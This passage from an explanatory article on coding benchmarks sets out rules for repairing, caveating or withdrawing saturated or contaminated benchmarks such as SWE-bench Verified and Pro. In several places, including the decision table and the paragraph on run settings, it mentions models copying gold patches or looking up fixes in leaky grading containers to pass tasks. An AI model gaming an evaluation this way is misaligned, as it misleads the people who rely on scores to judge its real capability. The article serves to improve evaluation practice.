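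Testing models on a different kind of work can also reveal differences that a saturated benchmark hides. On the repaired Pro tasks, the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 scored within four points of the best system. On ViBench, no open-weight model that Replit tested delivered a fully working product. Catasta's abstract doesn't name the models tested, so Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 may not be among them. Still, a buyer who wants whole products built shouldn't assume that models with nearly equal bug-fixing scores will build them equally well.

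### Decision rules

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists seven grounds for withdrawing a benchmark, fully or partially: saturation, contamination, skewed data, a high rate of labelling errors, tasks that no longer matter, assumptions that no longer hold, and labels whose meaning has drifted. In a partial withdrawal, the owner updates the benchmark and keeps the sound parts. The paper deliberately sets no thresholds, but the evidence on coding benchmarks allows somewhat more specific rules.

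| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The model can reach the fix, or its container also does the grading | Change the run setting, rerun, and stop quoting the old scores |
| Reviewers can identify the faulty tasks, and enough sound ones remain | Repair, and publish under a new version number |
| Models have probably seen many of the fixes in training | Add a caveat, and don't use small leads to rank different companies' models |
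| The leaders are tied near the top, but the tasks are sound | Keep it for cost, reliability, weaker models and detecting breakage |
| The best score is above what an honest model could reach | Suspend it for the leading models until somebody has read the passes on the faulty tasks |
| The task no longer resembles work that anyone needs, or the tests can't tell good patches from bad ones | Withdraw it |
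| The grader has a flaw that affects every task, and nobody will fix it | Withdraw it |

When several findings apply, it makes sense to fix the run setting first. This takes the least work, and the other checks depend on it, because a run that copied the gold patch can't show whether a task's instructions are fair. CAIS did this with Pro, using one set-up for every model. Changing grades afterwards works less well, partly because it corrects only the lookups that the reviewer notices.

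Contamination is harder to act on. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that an owner can remove the leaked data. That works if only a few items have leaked, but on Verified it would leave about 174 of the 500 tasks for most of the leading systems of 2025, and fewer for each new generation. Keeping the benchmark with a caveat is more practical. It remains fairly safe for comparing scaffolds that run the same model, because they have the same memorised fixes available and most of the difference between their scores comes from the scaffolds. Epoch AI in effect does this with Verified, which it still runs under the label "Flawed".

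By these rules, OpenAI was right to stop using Verified for its leading models, since the benchmark was contaminated and the best score on it was within three points of the ceiling. It was also reasonable for OpenAI to withdraw support for Pro in July, because readers couldn't then tell which published scores came from leaky containers or which tasks were sound. The later repair showed that Pro didn't need to be scrapped. But the repaired version was already saturated when it was released, so it belongs in the fourth row of the table.

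Benchmark owners rarely have a reason to make these decisions promptly. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that companies gain little by dropping a benchmark on which their models score well, and that its creators want to protect their reputations and past work. They recommend that every benchmark launch with a retirement plan and that outside bodies be able to withdraw a benchmark if its owner won't. They also recommend an appeals process, which seems wise because many critics of benchmarks are launching competing ones.

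A few habits make any of these decisions less disruptive. If evaluators save every patch, they can regrade old runs when the tests change, as Artificial Analysis did for the latest version of Terminal-Bench. They can also run both the old and new benchmarks on the same models for a while, which would have shown readers that GPT-5.5's 11-point rise came from the switch. A withdrawal notice should explain how to read published scores, since people will keep quoting them for years.
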